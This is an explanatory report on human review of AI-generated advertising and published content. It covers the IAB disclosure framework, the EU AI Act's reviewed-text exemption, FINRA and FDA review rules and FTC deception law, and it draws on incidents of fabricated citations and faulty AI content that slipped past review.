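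To support a copyright claim, the lawyer needs a record of what people contributed, including drafts, edits and the names of those who made them. Venable's speakers advised companies to keep such records and to have employees refine the output substantially. But these records may contain prompts that hurt the company in a dispute, and every further edit needs a new sign-off. The extra work makes sense for a character the company wants to use for years but hardly for a banner that runs for a week.

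### AI-governance review

An AI-governance reviewer checks how the marketer made the advertisement. Her team should already have approved the tool and entered it in the inventory, so for a single item she asks whether the marketer used that tool, whether the approval covers this use, and what the marketer put into the tool. Approval to brainstorm with a model doesn't cover putting a generated face in a national campaign. If the marketer uploaded a real customer's photograph to base Karen on, that may have created a privacy problem that isn't visible in the finished picture.

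The team also keeps the incident records. If a woman complains that Karen has her face, someone has to log the complaint and decide whether staff may go on using the tool. Staff need to follow the rules for this in practice because, as one of Venable's speakers warned, a policy the company ignores can become damaging evidence in a dispute.

Standards for managing AI, such as the Generative AI Profile from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, apply across industries. IAB offers more specific guidance on whether an advertisement needs an AI label.

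### The IAB disclosure framework

IAB (2026) published its *AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* in January and a second version in August. The framework is voluntary and turns on what IAB calls materiality: an advertisement needs a label if its use of AI could give a reasonable consumer a false idea of what is real, what is true or what a person made. The number of AI tools involved doesn't matter. PPC Land lists three criteria beneath that test:

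- whether a reasonable consumer could be misled about the nature or origin of the content
- whether AI affects how the advertisement presents the product, its performance or other people's approval of it, in ways that influence purchases
- whether the content falls outside what consumers expect from ordinary advertising production

In one of IAB's examples, a supplement company places photographs of its real bottles against AI-generated kitchens and gyms. The advertisement doesn't need a label unless it also shows a photorealistic AI-generated woman holding the bottle, in which case it needs one such as "AI-generated person". Her words don't need a label, because IAB generally exempts text and leaves false claims to existing law.

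Much of the framework sets rules by category of content. An image generated from a prompt needs a label unless it is obviously unrealistic, however much a person edits it afterwards. The company could therefore edit Karen's picture enough to claim copyright in its changes and still have to label it.

As well as a visible label, IAB wants machine-readable metadata in every file that involved AI. The metadata uses C2PA, a technical standard for recording how a file was created and edited. IAB adds two fields, which record whether the AI use met the threshold for disclosure and whether the advertiser applied a label. If Karen's file reads "met" and "no", a platform can flag or reject it. But if a reviewer wrongly enters "not met", the two fields are consistent, so checking them won't reveal the mistake. Compressing the file or taking a screenshot can also remove the metadata.

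IAB advises each company to appoint an AI Disclosure Lead from marketing operations, brand safety or compliance within 60 days. The lead trains the creative and media teams, answers their questions and takes ambiguous cases to the lawyers. IAB does not want the lead to approve every item, since that would create a bottleneck. Teams answer four questions before launch: whether they used AI, which tools they used, whether the use requires disclosure and whether the label is present and visible. The lawyers then confirm the disclosure decision and the wording as part of their normal review.

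The advertiser remains accountable throughout and cannot delegate that responsibility. An agency that creates and controls the content may share it, but a platform does not take it over. Under the August version, if an advertiser relies on a platform to display the label and the label doesn't appear, the advertiser has failed to disclose. PPC Land reports that platforms mostly display the label on content generated with their own tools, but do so much less for files made elsewhere.

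IAB's case against labelling everything has some merit, because people may learn to ignore labels or assume that unlabelled content is more genuine than it is. But its members also have money at stake, and a company that decides for itself whether its advertisement needs a label has a financial reason to leave it off. The framework cites a finding from NYU Stern that disclosing the use of generative AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%. In IAB's own research, 73% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers said that disclosure would increase their likelihood of buying or have no effect on it, so survey answers may not be a good predictor of clicks.

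The IAB framework is also looser than some laws. It exempts an authorised clone of a living person's voice in an ordinary endorsement from disclosure, but the EU's AI Act does not, and IAB tells advertisers in the EU to follow the stricter rule. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* recommends EU-standard labels by default for any advertisement that might foreseeably reach the EU. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that in New York, using a synthetic performer triggers the duty to disclose whether or not anyone is misled. IAB exempts generated people in the background, but the New York act has no such exception. A reviewer who knew only the IAB rules might therefore leave out a label that the law requires.

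IAB's August version changed at least one detail of the January recommendations, although Marketing Dive describes it as an expansion that leaves them unchanged. In January, IAB preferred a text label and allowed an icon only where text would seriously weaken the advertisement. Under the August announcement, US advertisers can choose freely between a sparkle icon and text.

Neither version solves the problem of volume. IAB cites a Cadbury campaign with 130,000 different AI videos for local Indian businesses and concedes that human review before launch is impractical at that scale. If an advertisement is built from an approved template, it inherits the label of any part that needs one. If a model creates the parts as it serves the advertisement, the company can only write the disclosure rules in advance and let software apply them.

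### Where the reviews overlap and what falls between them

The Karen ad should fail all three reviews. The brand reviewer would send it back because the redrawn bottle says it holds 120 capsules and the real one holds 60. The legal reviewer would find no customer who said the quoted words and no trial that supports them. The AI-governance reviewer would find no label or metadata entry identifying the ad as AI-generated.

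The reviews overlap most on the label. The AI-governance reviewer applies the labelling threshold, the lawyer confirms the decision, and the brand reviewer checks the label's size and position. Reviewers may all relax once the label is in place. With "AI-generated person" in clear type under Karen's picture, the advertisement would meet IAB's labelling rule and probably New York's law. But it would still imply that a customer had slept through every night, and the sleep claim would still lack evidence.

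Reviewers miss other faults when one of them knows something that another needs but hasn't been told. If the file doesn't record that the model generated Karen, the lawyer may take her for a real customer and ask only for a signed permission form. Reviewers can also miss words inside a picture. If the model prints "400 mg" on a bottle of 200 mg capsules, the brand reviewer may check only the colours and logo, and the lawyer only the caption, so neither notices the wrong dose.

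A short fact sheet attached to each draft would close most of these gaps. It would state which parts are AI-generated, who the people in the picture are, where any quotation came from and which document supports each claim. A marketer who knows the answers can fill it in within minutes. If she doesn't know whether a quotation came from a real customer, the sheet lets the lawyer see the problem before reading the advertisement.

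### Who decides when they disagree

Suppose the company drops Karen's name and quotation. The generated woman now only holds the bottle, beside a modest claim supported by the trial. The brand reviewer wants a small sparkle icon in the corner, which satisfies IAB. The lawyer wants the words "AI-generated person" because New York requires conspicuous disclosure and its act has no provision stating that an icon is enough.

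Under IAB's framework, lawyers confirm whether an advertisement needs a label and whether the wording is right, so the lawyer should decide this dispute. IAB offers no general rule for other disputes, so each company has to write its own. A majority vote would let two reviewers who haven't read the trial outvote the one who has. It is better to let each reviewer stop an item on her own subject, so that a picture has to satisfy the brand reviewer on looks and the lawyer on legality.

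Many legal questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, however. A lawyer may say that a claim is probably defensible but that a regulator could challenge it. Whether to take that risk is a business decision. A named senior manager, preferably one whose sales target doesn't depend on the campaign, should make it in writing, with the lawyer's advice attached.

### How many companies have these reviewers

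There appears to be no published survey of how many companies have all three roles. The nearest figures come from IAB's *State of Data 2026* (2026), for which IAB and BWG Global surveyed 430 senior decision-makers at US brands and agencies. Of these, 37% said they used mandatory human oversight of AI outputs or planned to within the next one to two years. The equivalent figures were 35% for a list of approved AI uses, 34% for regulatory compliance checks and 31% for brand integrity protocols.

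These figures are weak evidence of who reviews advertisements. The respondents were describing AI that measures how well advertising works, and they reported procedures, which a company can have without making anyone responsible for them. The percentages also combine existing measures with planned ones, so the share with working oversight was presumably lower than 37%. Analysts were more likely than planners to expect problems from unclear ownership. Some companies were passing requirements on to their partners, and 37% of contracts between brands and agencies or other partners already contained AI-related clauses.

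Using AI for the content itself is much more common. In IAB's research with Sonata Insights, 83% of advertising executives said their companies had used AI in the creative process, up from 60% in 2024. The two surveys asked different people about different uses, so the gap between 83% and 37% does not measure how much content goes out unreviewed.

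## When does the law require human review, or reward it?

Neither EU nor US law generally requires a company to have a person check AI-generated content before publishing it. The EU's AI Act does reward review, by letting companies publish some texts without an AI label if they have reviewed them properly. Two American industries were reviewing material before use long before generative AI existed. Stockbrokers must have a qualified manager approve most of their advertising, and drug companies have medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material. But reviewing an advertisement doesn't excuse a company if the advertisement is deceptive.

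### The EU exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers, meaning businesses that use an AI system under their own authority, to disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if it has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

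These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gave makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Companies that publish the output got no extension, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

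Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't define human review, but the European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) do. The Commission approved their content on 20 July and put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. The guidelines appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker. They give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means.

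On that reading, most advertising copy falls outside the text rule. The rule covers only text that is open to a fairly large and indeterminate public and aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate, such as health, consumer safety or the economy. AI-written investor information on a listed company's website is covered. Advertisements and product descriptions are not covered if they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Now in three autumn colours" therefore needs neither a label nor a review. The sleep claim in the Karen advertisement may need one or the other, but the text must still aim to inform the public, and the guidelines don't explain when an advertisement with a single health claim does so.

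Human review doesn't exempt pictures from labelling. The Commission counts a realistic AI-generated person as a deep fake even if nobody like her exists, so Karen's picture would need a label. The redrawn bottle could need one too if it looks better than the real one. A picture of a real bottle against a generated kitchen generally wouldn't, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the product.

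The duty to label may also fall on someone other than the advertiser. According to Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*, a creative agency has to label the result if it alone decides whether and how to use AI. Jones Walker adds that a brand that selects the tools or directs their use is probably a deployer itself. On that view, Mondelez would struggle to argue that only its agencies were responsible for labelling, because it built its own platform for them.

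### Would a cursory approval qualify?

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can approve, change or reject the text on its merits. A spell-check, an automated review, an editorial policy that exists only on paper and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" are not enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human corrects the grammar, and the article would still need a label.

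By contrast, a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report is exempt if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it. The examples suggest that even a careful review by a marketer who knows nothing about emissions accounting would not exempt the report. Reviewing only a sample of texts presumably wouldn't exempt the rest, since each text must have been reviewed.

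The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off. Suppose a company's product-safety lawyer approves a recall notice, and a model then shortens it for social media. The short version is a new AI text that someone must review or label. If a human designer shortened it the same way, the exemption would survive under the guidelines, though the company's own sign-off should lapse in both cases.

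The Commission's guidelines are less clear about translation. The part on machine-readable marks lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark. But in the guidelines' example of a translated article that needs no label, a human has reviewed the translation. A company that approves a recall notice in English and publishes machine translations in twenty other languages would be safer having someone read each one.

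The guidelines don't specify how long a proper review takes or how many faults it must find, so a regulator will have trouble telling a careful approval from a careless one. Timestamps would reveal carelessness if a compliance officer approved 60 investor updates ten seconds apart, but not if she left each one open for five minutes while she answered email.

### What the company has to document

The European Commission (2026) published a code of practice on marking and labelling in June and has since confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to the code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but authorities will focus on whether signatories follow its measures. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission expects them to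 compare those methods with the code's.

For reviewed text, signatories to the final code commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and a person or company that holds editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

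An earlier draft was more specific. According to a submission from two journalists' organisations, SJF and NJ's *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), it would have required a company to record at least:

- who the responsible editor was
- what organisational, technical and human measures it used for prior review
- when someone approved the text
- which final version the approval covered

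The list is still sensible for a company that isn't a publisher and has no newsroom procedures to cite. DLA Piper expects the exemption to be most useful to organisations that can document a real editorial process. In *What Agencies and Marketers Need to Know About the EU AI Act*, Hetherington (2026) recommends logging who reviewed each item, when, and what changed as a result. The record of changes is the most informative part, because a reviewer who corrected two figures must have read the text, while "no changes" could mean that the draft was sound or that nobody read it. Logging the sources the reviewer checked would also help.

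Under the guidelines, the company should also publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility somewhere easy to find, such as the legal information on its website.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act is much more demanding, but it rarely applies to marketing. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

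When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 50 has no equivalent and doesn't mention automation bias, although an editor reading a fluent draft is surely exposed to it.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, and covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Writing advertisements isn't on the list, so the model that wrote the heater copy isn't high-risk even if the copy is dangerous. But the list does include systems meant for placing targeted job advertisements or influencing how people vote.

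The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). As of December 2026, the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight therefore don't yet apply to high-risk systems.

### Broker-dealers under FINRA Rule 2210

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, requires a registered principal to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A registered principal is a manager who has passed a qualifying examination. Rule 2210 defines a retail communication as written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy of each communication and a record of the principal's name and the approval date.

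The rule also requires a communication to be fair and balanced and not to omit a material fact if the omission would make it misleading. If a model writes that a bond fund "has paid investors every month for ten years", the principal has to check the payments and consider whether the text should mention that the fund's price fell.

Firms must also file some material with FINRA. During its first year, a new firm must file its widely distributed retail communications at least ten business days before first use. Many mutual fund advertisements must be filed within ten business days after first use. A firm doesn't have to file again if it only updates the figures in a template it has already filed. This exemption resembles the template review that other companies use for AI variations.

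The threshold of 25 people is hard to apply to generative AI. A principal must approve an email before a broker sends it to 10,000 clients. But if a model writes a different email for each client, the firm might argue that these are 10,000 pieces of correspondence, which it must supervise but need not approve one by one. That argument looks weak when the emails share a sales pitch, but the rule predates tools that make it so easy to vary each email.

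FINRA has so far applied its existing rules to AI tools. In May 2024 it told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool generates them, and that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail or institutional communications depending on who receives them. In a notice the following month, it reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. Firms do not have to follow these suggestions, but a principal must approve their retail communications.

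### Drug promotion

Drug companies review promotional material before using it, although in most cases no US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule requires them to. A company must submit its advertisements and promotional labelling for a prescription drug to the FDA on Form 2253 when it first uses them. Submitting material does not mean the FDA has approved it, and federal law bars the agency from requiring prior approval of an advertisement's content except in extraordinary circumstances. Companies must submit material earlier for drugs under accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit. They generally submit promotional material for these drugs 30 days before using it, and launch material before the drug is approved.

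The FDA usually sees a drug advertisement no earlier than the public does, so the company's own review committee is the main safeguard. The industry calls this medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review. The medical reviewer compares each claim with the clinical data, and the lawyer looks for liability and infringement. The regulatory reviewer checks that the advertisement agrees with the drug's approved labelling and gives a balanced account of benefits and risks. Pfizer's red, yellow and green labels were meant to direct this committee's attention.

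Drug makers that settle federal fraud investigations often sign corporate integrity agreements, which commonly require qualified regulatory, medical or legal staff to review promotional material.

Drug marketers have less guidance on AI than financial firms do. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and leaves promotional copy to the existing rules. In September 2025 the agency announced a crackdown on misleading drug advertising, with thousands of letters to companies, and said it was using AI to find and review advertisements. The FDA is therefore more likely to catch a misleading AI-generated claim that a company's MLR committee misses. The claim goes to the agency on the day of its first use, and software may now read submissions that officials would not have had time for.

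### Why review doesn't excuse a deceptive claim

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, and the care the company took is not part of the test. In *Chrysler v. FTC* (1977), a case about fuel-economy advertisements, a federal appeals court held that an advertiser is responsible for its misrepresentations even if it acted in good faith.

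Suppose the heater company's lawyer spent two hours on the claim "cuts heating bills by 40%" and approved it because she misread a test report. Buyers who save 5% have been misled as much as if nobody had reviewed the claim. If her review were a defence, a company could escape liability by paying for reviews that never stop a false claim.

The law does reward a review that secures evidence for advertising claims. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, so a test commissioned after a complaint comes too late. Review therefore helps the company's defence only if the reviewer withholds approval until the test report is on file.

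Review can also affect civil penalties. To obtain them for breach of an FTC rule, such as the ban on fake testimonials, the agency must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful, and courts weigh culpability when they set the amount. A record of honest checking may help the company on both points, but the record may also be used against it. If the file on Karen contains a lawyer's note, "we have no such customer", and the company published the quotation anyway, the note would be very strong evidence of the company's knowledge.

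Human review doesn't make content lawful under the other regimes either. A principal's signature doesn't make a misleading brokerage advertisement compliant, and MLR approval doesn't bind the FDA. In the EU, human review can remove the duty to label a text, but the rules on misleading advertising still apply.

### The dispute over review mandates

Critics argue that legislators have mandated human review without checking whether people can do it. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Green studied government decisions, but Williams made much the same complaint about the New York courts.

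This criticism applies to the rules on published content. The Commission requires reviewers to have knowledge and judgement, and FINRA requires them to pass an exam, but neither requires firms to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch. A principal who knows Rule 2210 well can still miss an invented figure in a well-written paragraph. Firms could test reviewers each quarter with planted errors without much difficulty.

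Defenders can reply that a mandate at least settles who is responsible. Jones Walker reads the EU exemption this way and describes its condition as "real human responsibility for accuracy". This is useful because someone must have the authority to refuse publication, and anyone harmed by the text knows whom to contact. FINRA's mandate is stronger because it puts an individual's name on each approval, and FINRA can discipline that individual. In the EU, editorial responsibility can rest with the publishing company, which was usually already answerable for its own text.

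The reply works better for FINRA's rule than for Article 50. If a principal approves an advertisement after a poor review, investors are no worse off than if nobody had reviewed it. Under Article 50, review lets the company leave off the label. If a reviewer catches 60% of faulty texts, the other 40% reach the public without a label showing that a model wrote them. The loss is modest, since a label describes where a text came from and not whether it is true. But the review replaces the label, and the company doesn't have to show readers or the regulator how often the review works.

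## What faulty content has been published, and what review had it passed?

In a survey by the marketing agency NP Digital, 36.5% of 565 US digital marketers said that false or inaccurate AI content had gone live. This gives a rough idea of how common the problem is, but the survey doesn't show what review the content had passed. The best evidence on review comes from a handful of incidents in which a court case, a freedom of information request or a chief executive revealed the details. In some, nobody had read the content before it was published, while in others people had checked it but missed the fault. One incident involved an advertisement that the company had published as intended.

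### What marketers say about their own errors

NP Digital (2026) published the survey in February. All the respondents used AI in their work, so the 36.5% who had seen errors go public don't represent marketers in general. Another 39.8% said that bad AI content had almost gone live. *AI Hallucinations, Errors, and Accuracy*, the write-up by the agency's co-founder, Patel, also puts the share who had seen errors go public at "over 43%", which contradicts the 36.5%. This may be a slip, because the write-up also gives 43.5% for completely false information as a type of published mistake. Inappropriate or brand-unsafe content was more common than false information, at 53.9%, and formatting glitches were almost as common, at 42.5%, so many of the published errors were probably not factual.

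The survey's figure for unreviewed content is less reliable. Patel gives 23% in one place as the share of marketers who feel fully comfortable using AI output without review, and in another as the share who skip review if they trust the tool enough. The press release, carried in Ethical Marketing News' *NP Digital's AI Hallucinations and Accuracy Report Reveals the Marketing Impact*, also mixes the two, with "feel comfortable" under the heading "Marketers Skip Human Review". Feeling comfortable without review doesn't mean the content goes unreviewed, because a manager may still read all of it.

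NP Digital also has a commercial interest in the subject. Patel ends by offering the agency's help in building a more reliable AI workflow, and the download page for NP Digital's *AI Hallucinations, Errors & Accuracy* collects phone numbers and email addresses for marketing. Patel doesn't explain how the agency found its respondents.

Even honest answers cover only errors that somebody noticed. A marketer whose heater advertisement gives the wrong wattage will answer no if nobody has spotted the mistake. Several colleagues may also report the same mistake. The more a person publishes, the more likely it is that at least one item has had an error. If each marketer had published 10 AI items and every item carried the same risk, 36.5% answering yes would mean that about one item in 22 had a known error. With 1,000 items each, it would mean about one in 2,200.

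The 39.8% and the 36.5% are shares of people, so they can't be used to work out what share of errors reviewers catch. Someone who let one error through may have stopped fifty others.

There appears to be no independent survey of published AI errors. The digital agency Reading Room, which like NP Digital has a commercial interest, surveyed UK marketers. According to CMOtech UK, respondents named security and compliance as the biggest barrier to getting more value from AI, yet did not always review its output systematically before using it. This supports NP Digital's suggestion that some content is published unreviewed, but it does not support any particular percentage.

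### The Sun-Times supplement that nobody checked

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of the titles and descriptions were false, according to the publisher's chief executive, whose apology Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. The authors were real, and one of them, Min Jin Lee, had to announce that she had not written "Nightshade Market" and would not be writing it.

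Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who produced the summer reading list with AI, should have been the first to check it. He said he normally vets such material but "missed this content entirely", PEN America reports. An editor at King Features, the Hearst company that sold the supplement to newspapers, should have checked it next, but it was unclear who there was responsible for editing Buscaglia, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025). King Features bans the use of AI to create content and said Buscaglia had not disclosed that he used it.

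The newspaper had the last chance to catch the error, but a spokesman for its owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody at the company had reviewed the supplement (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed the supplier had an editorial process. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same supplement, and its newsroom was not involved in it either.

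Staff losses probably don't explain the error. A fifth of the Sun-Times staff had accepted buyouts two months before (Connecticut Public, 2025), but the circulation department had bought the supplement, and a full newsroom would not have read it either. The ban on AI may have made things worse, because a writer who breaks a ban has good reason to hide it and an editor who trusts the ban has little reason to look for invented books.

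A book blogger noticed the fake titles the day after publication, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. King Features dismissed Buscaglia. The Sun-Times now requires licensed content to be labeled with its source, and a new standards team reviews that content with newsroom editors.

### The lawyers who read the article and missed its title

In spring 2025, the law firm Latham & Watkins was defending Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, against music publishers. An expert witness for Anthropic cited a statistics article in her written testimony. The article existed and supported her point, but the citation gave the wrong title and authors.

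One of the firm's lawyers explained how this happened in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025). After a colleague found the article with a Google search, the lawyer gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The team then checked the citation by hand. They opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported the testimony, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They missed the wrong title and authors, as well as two smaller errors from the same formatting step, including an extra word in a company's name.

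These reviewers had the time, the training and the correct article open. They seem to have concentrated on whether the source supported the claim, which is the harder and more important question, and missed a changed title that anyone could have checked against the article. The judge wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) that it was "not clear" how a completely changed title could have survived a manual check. The check may have been more cursory than the firm believed.

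The publishers' lawyers found the error and raised it at a hearing. The judge struck out the paragraph and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole testimony. Latham & Watkins responded with "multiple levels of additional review". These reviews will help less than they might appear to if the extra reviewers also concentrate on the substance.

A larger failure of the same kind followed in April 2026, when the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. The firm said it had not followed its own protocols (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). A secondary review also failed (Mukunda, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, 2026). Opposing lawyers discovered the errors (ABA Journal, *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden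 motion created by AI*). Sullivan & Cromwell then re-reviewed all its filings in the case and said it was considering changes to its training and review. Less is publicly known about what its reviewers did, so the smaller error in the Anthropic case is more informative.

### Deloitte's two accounts of its review

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited books and an article that don't exist and quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

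Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. After finishing the analysis, the team had used AI tools for publishing tasks, which were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Latham & Watkins had likewise asked a model only to format a citation. Both firms might well have put such a task in the lowest tier of a risk-based review system, but a model that "completes" a citation can add a factual claim that nobody has verified.

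The letter says that staff were trained to check all AI output against the sources, and that someone reviewed this output but corrected only some of the errors. Six weeks later, in a letter published as Deloitte (2025), the chief executive of Deloitte Australia apologised to the client and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if someone looked through the citations without opening the sources, which would place the incident somewhere between a failed review and no review.

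Sullivan & Cromwell also blamed a failure to follow its rules. That explanation may be accurate, but it is convenient for a firm because it places no blame on the rules themselves.

The client had also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues" three days before the final version was due. Nine concerned broken links in the footnotes, three concerned page numbers, and none was about whether a source existed.

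Fortune (2025) credits Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, with alerting the media. The department received a journalist's questions on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte first said the problems were limited to the footnotes and reference list, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text.

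The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. In further letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a senior official complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the contract, CFO Dive reports. By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

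Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review, which the firm said it did without AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with a version that made further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Apparently the reviewers did not find every error, even though they knew the report contained some and had weeks to look.

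Rudge's more serious objection was that the original claims seemed never to have been based on evidence, because the new version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones. Deloitte maintains that the corrections didn't affect its findings. Checking that every source exists would not settle whether the claims were based on evidence, since a writer can find a real source for a claim after making it.

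### What the reviewer would have had to know

A reviewer may also read carefully but lack the knowledge to see the fault. This is hard to establish from outside because companies rarely say who approved an item. The official who checked Deloitte's footnotes may be an example. She was an assistant director in a programme office and, unlike Rudge, may not have known welfare law, so a fake title in that field could have looked normal to her. But a library catalogue search could have shown her that the books didn't exist, so the cause may have been what she set out to check as much as what she knew.

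The accounting firm KPMG published a marketing report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to their source, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. GPTZero gains publicity from such findings, but UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London separately said that the report's claims about their own use of AI were untrue or misleading. A KPMG reviewer could have checked the citations at her desk, but she would probably have had to ask the organisations to check some of the case studies.

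EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty schemes a month before KPMG withdrew its own. GPTZero counted more than 70% of the EY report's 27 citations as invented or wrong, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. EY has built an automated brand check for its own marketing, but a test of tone and layout would not have found these errors. KPMG said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources, and EY Canada said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. In these statements, neither firm said whether anyone had checked its report before publication.

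Advertisers don't always know their audience. In August 2026 the Chinese brand babysheep withdrew an AI-generated sleep pants video that stigmatised menstruation, apologised and promised better oversight, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Ad Stigmatizes Menstruation, Prompting Backlash and Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. OECD's *Supor Faces Backlash Over Inappropriate AI-Generated Advertisements* (2026) reports that the appliance maker Supor deleted offensive AI videos the same week and reviewed how it manages content. Both entries are AI-generated summaries, and neither indicates who, if anyone, watched the videos before publication. If a manager at babysheep watched the video and saw nothing wrong with it, more checks by the same person won't catch similar problems.

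### A McDonald's advertisement that came out as intended

McDonald's in the Netherlands released a 45-second AI-generated Christmas advertisement on 6 December 2025 and removed it three days later (Briscuso, 2025, *McDonald's Pulls 'God-Awful' AI-Generated Christmas Advert Just Days After Major Backlash*). The advertisement showed a string of holiday disasters and presented McDonald's as a refuge from them. Viewers called it soulless and disliked the odd-looking people in it.

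The Sweetshop, the production company behind McDonald's AI-generated Christmas ad, said that ten AI and post-production specialists had worked on it for seven weeks, according to TechRadar's *McDonald's pulls AI-generated Christmas ad after backlash over 'soulless' visuals*. The company was defending its work, so it had a reason to stress the effort. A reviewer should arguably have caught the distorted hands, but holiday misery was the idea behind the campaign and is unlikely to have been approved by accident.

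The advertisement is therefore little evidence of how well McDonald's reviewers find errors, because a reviewer who caught every false claim and unlicensed image would have passed it. McDonald's called the episode "an important learning", but it is unclear from that phrase whether the company changed how it approves advertisements.

### Why incidents can't give an error rate

None of these cases shows how often review fails. Suppose two companies each publish five faulty advertisements in a year, and newspapers report all of them:

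| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafts reviewed** | 10,000 | 500 |
| **Faulty drafts** | 100 | 10 |
| **Caught before publication** | 95 | 5 |
| **Faulty items published** | 5 | 5 |
| **Catch rate** | 95% | 50% |

A newspaper reader sees only the five published faults, so they would judge the two companies equally careless. Companies seldom publish how many items they review, and they have no reason to announce the errors they catch. Even the companies don't know how many faults went unnoticed.

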